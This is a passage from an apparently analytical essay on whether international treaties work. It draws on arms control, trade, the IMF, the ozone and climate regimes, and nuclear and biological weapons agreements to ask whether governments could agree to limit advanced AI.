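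If Downs and colleagues are right, treaties without enforcement should mostly be shallow. Their examples from arms control largely fit. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level and let both sides add missiles on submarines. The second SALT agreement reduced launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The START treaty of 1991 is harder to explain, because it cut warheads by about 40% with no formal means of punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements need little enforcement. They add that the Soviet Union was by then changing so much that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty.

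Trade is a better test of the theory that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because its rules became stricter over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. This pattern fits the theory, but it can't show that the deeper cuts would have failed without the new procedure. The United States later blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost the ability to hear cases in December 2019.

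Some violations look deliberate. Under the Washington naval treaty of 1922, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded the limit by about 3,000 tons. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about. Coe and Vaynman count the naval treaties among the agreements that states could monitor from outside, but the record suggests that states could monitor the number of ships much better than their size.

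### Do treaties select the willing or restrain them?

A treaty might attract governments that already intend to behave well and also keep them to it when their circumstances change, so the selection problem doesn't prove that treaties are useless. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects using Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, which forbids countries that accept it from restricting payments for trade and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

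In reply, von Stein asked in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) whether countries complied because of the commitment or because of whatever had led them to make it. Her statistical model estimated which countries sign and how they then behave, allowing for unseen differences that affect both. Her estimate was 13 points, about half the original.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that selection explained only a small part of the gap. When they removed only the selection correction from von Stein's model, the estimate rose from 13 points to about 16. Most of the remaining difference came from technical choices, especially how the models accounted for the time since a country had last imposed restrictions. They then compared signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, and got a result close to the original 27.

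Their method also has a weakness, because it can match countries only on measured characteristics, which don't include a government's private determination to keep its markets open. But even the lower estimate of the treaty's effect is substantial.

Simmons and Hopkins also point out that a government may change its policy before it signs, to make sure it can comply. A researcher who compares behaviour just before and just after signing would then conclude that the treaty required nothing new, even though the prospect of joining had caused the change. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing as one rough baseline for depth, which would make some treaties look shallower than they are.

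All of this evidence comes from finance, one of the fields where the 2022 review found that treaties work. A government that restricts payments harms itself as well as others, and banks and trading partners notice quickly. Neither is necessarily true of a secret AI project.

### Which kinds of tension have risen

People who doubt that governments can agree on AI often say that the world has become too hostile, and wars offer the clearest evidence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research project at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts an armed conflict when fighting that involves at least one state, over government or territory, kills at least 25 people in a year. *UCDP* (2026) reports that conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most in data going back to 1946. The total number of conflicts involving a state has risen more slowly. *UCDP* (2025) counted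 59 in 2023 and 61 in 2024, and there were 65 in 2025.

There were only eight conflicts, and they varied greatly. According to WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026), they include border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia as well as Russia's war against Ukraine, which accounted for 62% of battle deaths. Israel was a party to three of them, and none was between the United States and China.

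UCDP counted about 244,600 people killed in organised violence in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, gives more than 255,000 using data from the same programme, so the total is not settled. One-sided killing of civilians, rather than the new conflicts between states, accounts for the increase. Lebanon24's *العالم أمام رقم مقلق.. 2025 عام الحروب الأكثر دموية منذ عقود*, an Arabic news report on the Uppsala data, shows that such killing rose by more than 400% to 76,500, almost entirely because of massacres in Sudan. That rise is larger than the rise in the total, so deaths from all other organised violence, taken together, fell slightly. The provisional count for the first four months of 2026 is nearly double that for the same months in 2025.

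Death counts don't measure hostility that hasn't led to fighting. The economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello try to measure it with an index of geopolitical risk, based on the share of articles in major English-language newspapers that discuss war, terrorism and international threats. The index jumped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but stayed well below its peak after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It reflects what editors in a few countries find alarming, so a war in Sudan raises it much less than a threat to New York.

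Trade restrictions have risen too. Governments imposed roughly 3,000 new ones a year in 2022 and 2023, about three times as many as in 2019, according to figures from the monitoring group Global Trade Alert cited by the IMF. Such counts treat a minor subsidy the same as a large tariff increase. When the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100% in April 2025, they added only a handful of measures to the total.

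Votes in the UN General Assembly give a longer view of relations between the United States and China. In 2017, Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten developed a method that places each country on a scale based on its votes and corrects for changes in what the Assembly votes on. The United States and China were already far apart in the 2000s, when trade between them was growing fast, so distance in these votes is a poor sign of whether two governments can work together. A government risks little by supporting or opposing most resolutions, and many concern matters on which the two countries have no direct quarrel.

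Political hostility within countries has followed no common pattern. Researchers usually measure it as the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards its opponents, on a scale from 0 to 100. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared twelve rich democracies over four decades and found that the gap had widened in six and narrowed in the other six, so it is wrong to say that democracies in general have become too divided to cooperate. But the gap grew most in the United States, one of the two countries that matter most for AI, where it rose from about 27 points in 1978 to about 56 in 2020.

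### Does tension prevent agreements?

Treaty-making has slowed, but the timing doesn't match a rise in wars between states. Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters reported in 2014 that governments had deposited about 35 new multilateral treaties with the UN Secretary-General in each decade from the 1950s, but only 20 between 2000 and 2010, when wars between states were rare. The recent surge in such wars coincided with new treaties on the high seas in 2023, cybercrime in 2024 and pandemics in 2025. Governments may have signed fewer treaties because older ones already covered the obvious subjects, or because they came to prefer informal agreements, which these figures leave out.

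Counting treaties also doesn't measure their depth. If tension made governments settle for weaker terms, the number of treaties could stay the same while cooperation declined.

The best evidence on polarisation comes from experiments. Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, tested the argument that a divided country's promises are hard to believe because the next government may drop them. In a study published in 2022, she prompted some British adults to think about polarisation in the United States. They viewed the relationship between the two countries more negatively than other respondents did, and the effect was greater on views of its long-term prospects than on immediate security concerns. Myrick chose at random who received the prompt, so the difference can't be due to some respondents already being more worried about American politics.

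The experiment surveyed the public in an allied country, though, while the people judging an American promise on AI would be officials in Beijing. They have followed American politics for years and don't need a survey to remind them of its polarisation. They may already trust American promises much less because of it, or they may care so much more about American power that polarisation hardly matters to them. A survey of the British public can't distinguish between these possibilities.

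Nationalist and populist governments are a more visible threat to international bodies, but the statistical evidence is less clear than news coverage suggests. In a 2019 study of about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found that nationalism in the departing country was not the main driver. Countries were more likely to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members and when other states had already left. The study predates the American orders in January 2025 to withdraw from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and nationalism is only one part of populism.

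A populist government can also obstruct an organisation without leaving it. Allison Carnegie, Richard Clark and Noah Zucker found in 2024 that governments with populist leaders tend to withhold scientific information from international organisations. Withholding information may matter more for AI than withdrawals do, because a channel for reporting incidents would be useless if a government kept it open but reported nothing.

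These studies compare governments that differ in many ways besides populism. A financial crisis, for instance, could bring a populist to power and also make a country less willing to pay for international bodies. The statistics would then link populism to obstruction even if a non-populist leader would have behaved the same way.

Comparisons between rivals are even easier to misread. Britain and France have no treaty limiting the nuclear missiles they could aim at each other, because neither fears the other's missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several such treaties while each had thousands of warheads ready to use against the other. Anyone who compared pairs of nuclear powers would find that hostile pairs are more likely to have arms control treaties, simply because friendly pairs don't need them.

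Following the same two rivals over time is more informative. The first SALT agreement came during a thaw, and the 1987 missile treaty came as relations were improving again. But better relations may have made the treaties possible, the negotiations may have improved relations, or both may have followed from changes in Moscow. There are too few agreements to determine statistically which explanation is right. The Cold War record does show that enemies sometimes sign arms agreements. It gives less hope for an ambitious one, because the agreements reached while the rivalry was still firmly in place, such as SALT, mostly let both sides build what they had already planned.

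## Ozone and climate compared

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required much more of governments than the SALT agreements had. Its signatories agreed to cut back, and soon to abandon, a class of chemicals that many industries relied on. Ten years later, many of the same governments attempted something similar for greenhouse gases, but global emissions kept rising. Protection is a public good in both cases. We can't prove from two cases which of their differences mattered, but any good explanation of why cooperation fails should fit both.

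### The Montreal Protocol, step by step

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift upwards, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. But when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs or unusual winds had caused this "ozone hole". The negotiators relied mainly on forecasts of slow, worldwide thinning of the ozone layer. A panel organised by NASA confirmed the role of CFCs only in March 1988.

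The first version of the treaty was fairly modest. It required rich countries to cut their production and consumption of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by the late 1990s, and gave developing countries ten more years.

The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If no other country had joined, the same cuts would still have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion, or $65 for every dollar spent. The gap between costs and benefits is central to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), which compares the country's ready adoption of the ozone treaty with its rejection of the later climate treaty, and points out that acting alone on ozone was already worthwhile. Estimates that run to 2165 and put a price on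 lives are very uncertain, but the benefits of acting alone would exceed the costs even if the $1.4 trillion estimate were fifty times too high.

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years. It shelved its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, partly because American producers expected rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told senators that the science didn't justify deep cuts. Three weeks later, after the NASA panel had reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the more expensive chemicals that would replace them. Scholars disagree about whether the science or the prospect of profit did more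 to change its position.

The treaty also made staying out expensive through issue linkage. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989. Later they had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and buying goods from non-members that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, whose exporters stood to lose customers, joined in 1992.

Trade limits alone did not persuade China and India to join, as both expected hundreds of millions of families to buy their first refrigerator. They refused until richer countries agreed to pay the extra cost of switching chemicals. The parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover this cost in London in 1990, and both countries had joined the agreement by 1992.

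Governments could tighten the treaty without negotiating a new one. For chemicals already on the list, a large enough majority can speed up the schedule for every party, including those that vote against the change. The parties used this power to bring the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 2000, and then to 1996. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. The latest, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. It aims to cut their use by about 80% by 2047 and could prevent up to half a degree of warming by 2100. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026.

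KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the parties have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The latest full UN assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (Braun, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*, 2023). The next assessment is due at the end of 2026. Progress isn't smooth from year to year. In ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), American government scientists attribute that year's large hole to the weather and say it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

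The treaty still exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that hardly any would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) finds that these leaks are slowing the recovery. Funding is also getting tighter. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, but the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

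Scientists can catch some cheating without visiting a factory, because air samples show roughly how much of each gas is escaping. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Atmospheric measurements of one HFC now show a similar mismatch with what governments report.

### Kyoto, Paris and the talks of 2026

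The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, by 2008–2012. It set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. In July 1997, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. Barrett wrote in 1998 that several senators wanted a vote on it only so they could reject it. President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001.

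Kyoto looked like a much worse deal for the United States than the ozone treaty had. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that it would cost the country about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits, or 4 cents for every dollar spent. Later estimates of the damage from climate change are much higher, so the same calculation would look better today, but the senators of 1997 voted on what they believed at the time.

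Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States, and most of the remaining countries met their targets. Russia and Ukraine did so easily because their emissions had already collapsed along with the Soviet economy, so the targets required little of them. The penalty for missing a target was weak. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, but it could negotiate an easier target for that period or leave the treaty. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving, before any penalty could apply.

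Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each chose its own target and there is no penalty for missing it. Barack Obama accepted the agreement without asking the Senate. Donald Trump took the United States out in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris, which the Senate had approved. Each reversal followed a change of governing party, as the argument about polarisation predicts.

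Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists. The UN Environment Programme has warned that the world is heading for 2.8°C of warming this century (Vasilopoulos, *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*). Governments set a limit of "well below" 2°C in Paris.

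COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya in November 2026, was the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overall agreement. Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit call to phase out fossil fuels. The Saudi negotiator argued that Arab countries had caused less than 2% of historical emissions and that rich industrial countries should carry most of the burden. The European Union, Britain and several island states refused to accept a text that didn't mention fossil fuels. The United States stayed away for the second year running.

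Accounts differ on who was to blame. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the Turkish presidency said Saudi Arabia had accepted a compromise mention of fossil fuels, and the EU then objected to provisions on trade. In its statement in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, described a deep split between rich and poor countries over money. Delegates did agree on 36 narrower items, so the talks weren't a complete failure.

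Shipping causes nearly 3% of greenhouse gas emissions, and governments came close to a binding rule on them. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft that would charge large ships for emissions above a limit. Before the vote to adopt it that October, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. In December 2026 they postponed it again, until 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

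The American government argued that the rules would force ships to use expensive fuels that are not widely available, and would harm global trade. Oil producers including Saudi Arabia and Russia called for realistic timetables and consensus, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). German shipowners wanted the global rules because they already face similar ones in Europe that many of their competitors escape. cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) reports that their association warned of distorted competition.

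### Was free riding the cause?

Free-riding theory explains the different outcomes by countries' incentives. The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, gained from cutting them even if no other country did, and the ozone treaty used trade limits or payments to give most other countries a reason to join. The United States stood to lose from Kyoto, which did little to discourage countries from staying out. CFC production was also concentrated in fewer countries than greenhouse gas emissions are. The United States and the European Community made roughly three-quarters of the world's CFCs, while *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy* (Keohane and Victor, 2016) puts the combined share of China and the United States at only about a third of greenhouse gas emissions.

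The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger rejected this account of climate politics in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argued that if fear of free riders were the main obstacle, governments would make their policies depend on what others do, and would do little without a treaty that controls free riding. After reviewing statistics, archives and interviews, they concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, with or without such a treaty. Plenty of history supports them. Finland taxed carbon in 1990, two years before the UN climate convention. The EU opened its carbon market in 2005, after the United States had abandoned Kyoto, and no other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in Trump's first term. Aklin and Mildenberger think conflict within countries between those who would gain from climate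 policy and those who would lose is enough to explain the record, without free riding.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither of these predictions, so the evidence can't count against those models. For example, suppose the first tonne of emissions a country cuts costs it $1, the second $2, the third $3, and so on. Each tonne cut is worth slightly more than $3 to the country and slightly more than $30 to the world. The country will cut three tonnes without any treaty, whatever its neighbours do. Cutting thirty would be best for the world, so the country is free riding heavily even though it acts first and alone.

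The reply is correct about the models. But if free riding is compatible with governments acting alone and ignoring each other, those who believe it is the main obstacle need some other evidence. Aklin and Mildenberger made this objection in their response, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They had conceded in 2020 that much of the record fits both theories equally well.

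Surveys of the public don't settle the matter. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked people in 26 countries and found little support for cutting emissions only if others do, though many were willing to punish polluters in other ways, such as with economic sanctions. *They reduce, we reduce*, a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, found that those who thought other countries were making an effort supported climate policy at home more strongly. But people who care about the climate may simply be more hopeful about what other countries are doing. Experiments can rule that out, and Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three across ten large emitters. Unconditional foreign pledges raised support, but promises to act if others act, the basic tool of a treaty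 against free riding, did not.

The US Senate's 2022 vote on the Kigali Amendment helps distinguish between the theories better than opinion polls do. The Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. Most of the amendment's benefit comes from limiting warming, so the temptation to free ride was much the same as under Kyoto. But American chemical companies held patents on the replacements for HFCs and lobbied for the amendment. This supports Aklin and Mildenberger's theory, although the amendment was also cheap and will eventually restrict trade with countries that stay out.

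A pure free-riding theory does not explain the shipping dispute well either. The United States obstructed the rules rather than free riding on them. It threatened countries that wanted to pay, using issue linkage to prevent a public good. The charge would have applied to ships of every flag, so governments could hardly free ride, and those that expected to lose from the rules had to stop them.

The Senate resolution of 1997 is harder to classify. Its demand for limits on developing countries suggests a fear of free riders, but industries that opposed any limits could have used the same argument to hide their motive. If the fear was sincere, opposition should have softened when China accepted a target under the Paris Agreement. It didn't soften much, but that doesn't show the fear was insincere. China had promised only that its emissions would stop rising by about 2030, and a senator who was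 worried about free riders could have found that inadequate.

Conflict within countries therefore seems to explain American reversals and obstruction by oil producers better than free riding does. Global incentives barely changed between November 2020, when the United States left the Paris Agreement, and February 2021, when it returned. Free riding better explains why even willing governments do less than they would all like. *Catalytic cooperation* (Hale 2018) is more hopeful about such partial efforts, because early action by a few countries can make later action cheaper for the rest. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere, for example, helped to bring down the price of solar panels.

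### Which features advanced AI shares

| | Ozone in 1987 | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies, mostly American and European | Every country and nearly every industry | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Substitutes | Within reach, at modest cost | Cheap for electricity, costly for some industries | Existing models for many uses, nothing equivalent for superintelligence |
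| Harm | Measured over Antarctica, cause still in dispute | Measured and visible, but gradual | Some harms visible, catastrophe only predicted |
| Who gains from restraint | The largest producer country, even alone | Mostly future generations and hot, poor countries | Everyone if the danger is real, mainly laggards if it isn't |

AI looks much more like ozone than climate change in its number of producers. Magraw (2008) objected that far more activities cause climate change than ozone loss, and had in mind farms, cars, power stations and steelworks. Governments could regulate a few AI companies far more easily than all of those.

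The comparison with ozone is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, so DuPont could give up CFCs and keep its customers. A company that gave up building more powerful models would have nothing similar to sell instead. The nearest equivalent would be a safer way of building equally capable AI. A company that had one might well lobby for rules that its competitors couldn't meet, much as the American chemical companies did over HFCs. Some companies could also survive a cap more easily than others. AI is almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google and Alibaba have other large sources of income.

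The ozone case gives some hope that governments can act before harm is certain, since they signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the ozone hole. But those governments had a chemical theory, thirteen years of research on it, and instruments that could show whether ozone was falling. There is no comparable way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping control.

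American officials in 1987 could also cite a calculation that the United States would gain even if it acted alone. No government has an agreed calculation of this kind for AI. A country whose restraint would remove much of the danger might have good reason to act first, as the United States did on ozone, but it would still have to worry about what a rival might do with the lead. The ozone negotiators never faced this problem, because no country could dominate another by making more CFCs.

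## Nuclear and biological weapons compared

A country that secretly keeps its missiles may be able to dictate terms to a rival that gave up its own. The United States and the Soviet Union still limited their nuclear forces for decades without trusting each other. In the same years, both belonged to a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke on an enormous scale. American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos but not the work inside Soviet laboratories.

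### Why the first plan failed

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

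Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: countries would ban and destroy the bombs first, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

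Each side proposed that the other go first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories and stop its research while the Americans still had bombs. Even after scrapping them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. This is a commitment problem, and Jervis's advice to split a bargain into small steps would have been hard to follow, because the step that mattered was going from no bombs to one. A better plan might also have failed, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans offered.

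### What satellites and inspectors could see

Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958. Tests in the atmosphere scatter radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far away, but seismometers of the time couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and regarded anything more as spying.

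The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. The following summer they set up a hotline and agreed to leave underground tests out of a test ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 covers tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Both countries kept testing underground, and each conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

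Satellites made the next agreements possible. A missile silo takes months to dig, and from the early 1960s each side could photograph the other's silos from space. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which froze missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. Both agreements relied on what diplomats called "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its forces from them. The ABM Treaty restricted defences because a country with good missile defences could strike first and hope to stop the few missiles its victim had left. Its rival would build more missiles to prevent that, which is another example of the security dilemma.

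In 1983 American satellites spotted the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. The United States complained until 1989, when the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear down the radar, which had never gone into operation.

Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and by the 1970s one missile could carry ten, so governments needed inspectors to count them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors visited missile, bomber and submarine bases. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about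 their forces.

| Treaty | What it limited | Main means of checking | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples, seismometers, satellites | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | United States left in 2002 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
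| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | United States left in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Satellites and inspectors | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites and inspectors | Expired in February 2026 |

### How the limits ended

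President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He argued that the country needed defences against states such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to the treaty, and did not base the decision on Russian cheating. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, as his answer to American missile defences.

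Alleged cheating mattered more with the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and American intelligence officials later said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with launchers in Romania. Trump withdrew from the treaty in 2019, about a decade after the alleged violation began. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many missiles in the banned range as it liked.

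New START's inspections ended long before its limits did. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same.

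Trump called the offer a good idea, but his government never formally answered it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. He said Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington had accused Russia of blocking inspections but never of exceeding the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said that American intelligence could tell whether Russia was complying. If she is right, the limits held for almost six years without inspections because satellites and other intelligence could detect violations. The limits may also have held because neither country wanted more deployed warheads in those years.

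The American government's main objection was that the treaty covered too little. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said it left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports. Russia replied that any wider treaty should include Britain and France.

No binding agreement has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Russia's foreign ministry had just declared both countries free of all obligations under the treaty, according to The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*. American and Russian commanders did reopen a line of communication that had been closed since 2021. In late September, after the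 six months would have ended, the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about reducing the number of nuclear weapons. In their joint text, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text contains no limits on those weapons and no steps towards setting limits.

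China has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi left this demand out of his published statement, but one omission is weak evidence that China is softening its position. On the same morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks him to give up 2,000. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* also reports that the demand still stands.

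### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is an agreement between countries that have nuclear weapons and countries that don't. Five countries kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The rest promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear industry, and got access to peaceful nuclear technology in return.

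President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, as are American security guarantees to countries such as Germany and Japan. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq showed the limits of inspection in the 1980s, when it ran a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it had declared. After inspectors discovered this in 1991, many countries agreed to give them wider access.

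Members review the treaty about every five years. The review that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. Negotiators had already cut the draft's call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

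Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each of the three failures on a single regional dispute and thinks review conferences shouldn't focus on such issues. The conference's president agreed that the sentence on Iran was a very important reason for the failure, but said other sections were in difficulty too. The failure has no legal effect, and the treaty's ban and inspections continue. The attacks may do more damage than the failure to agree on a document, because a government that expects to be bombed anyway has less reason to show inspectors where its facilities are.

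### A ban that nobody could check

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that further research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspected government may have a veto.

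Western governments accepted this partly because they believed nobody could verify such a ban. Equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a country can destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a small sample.

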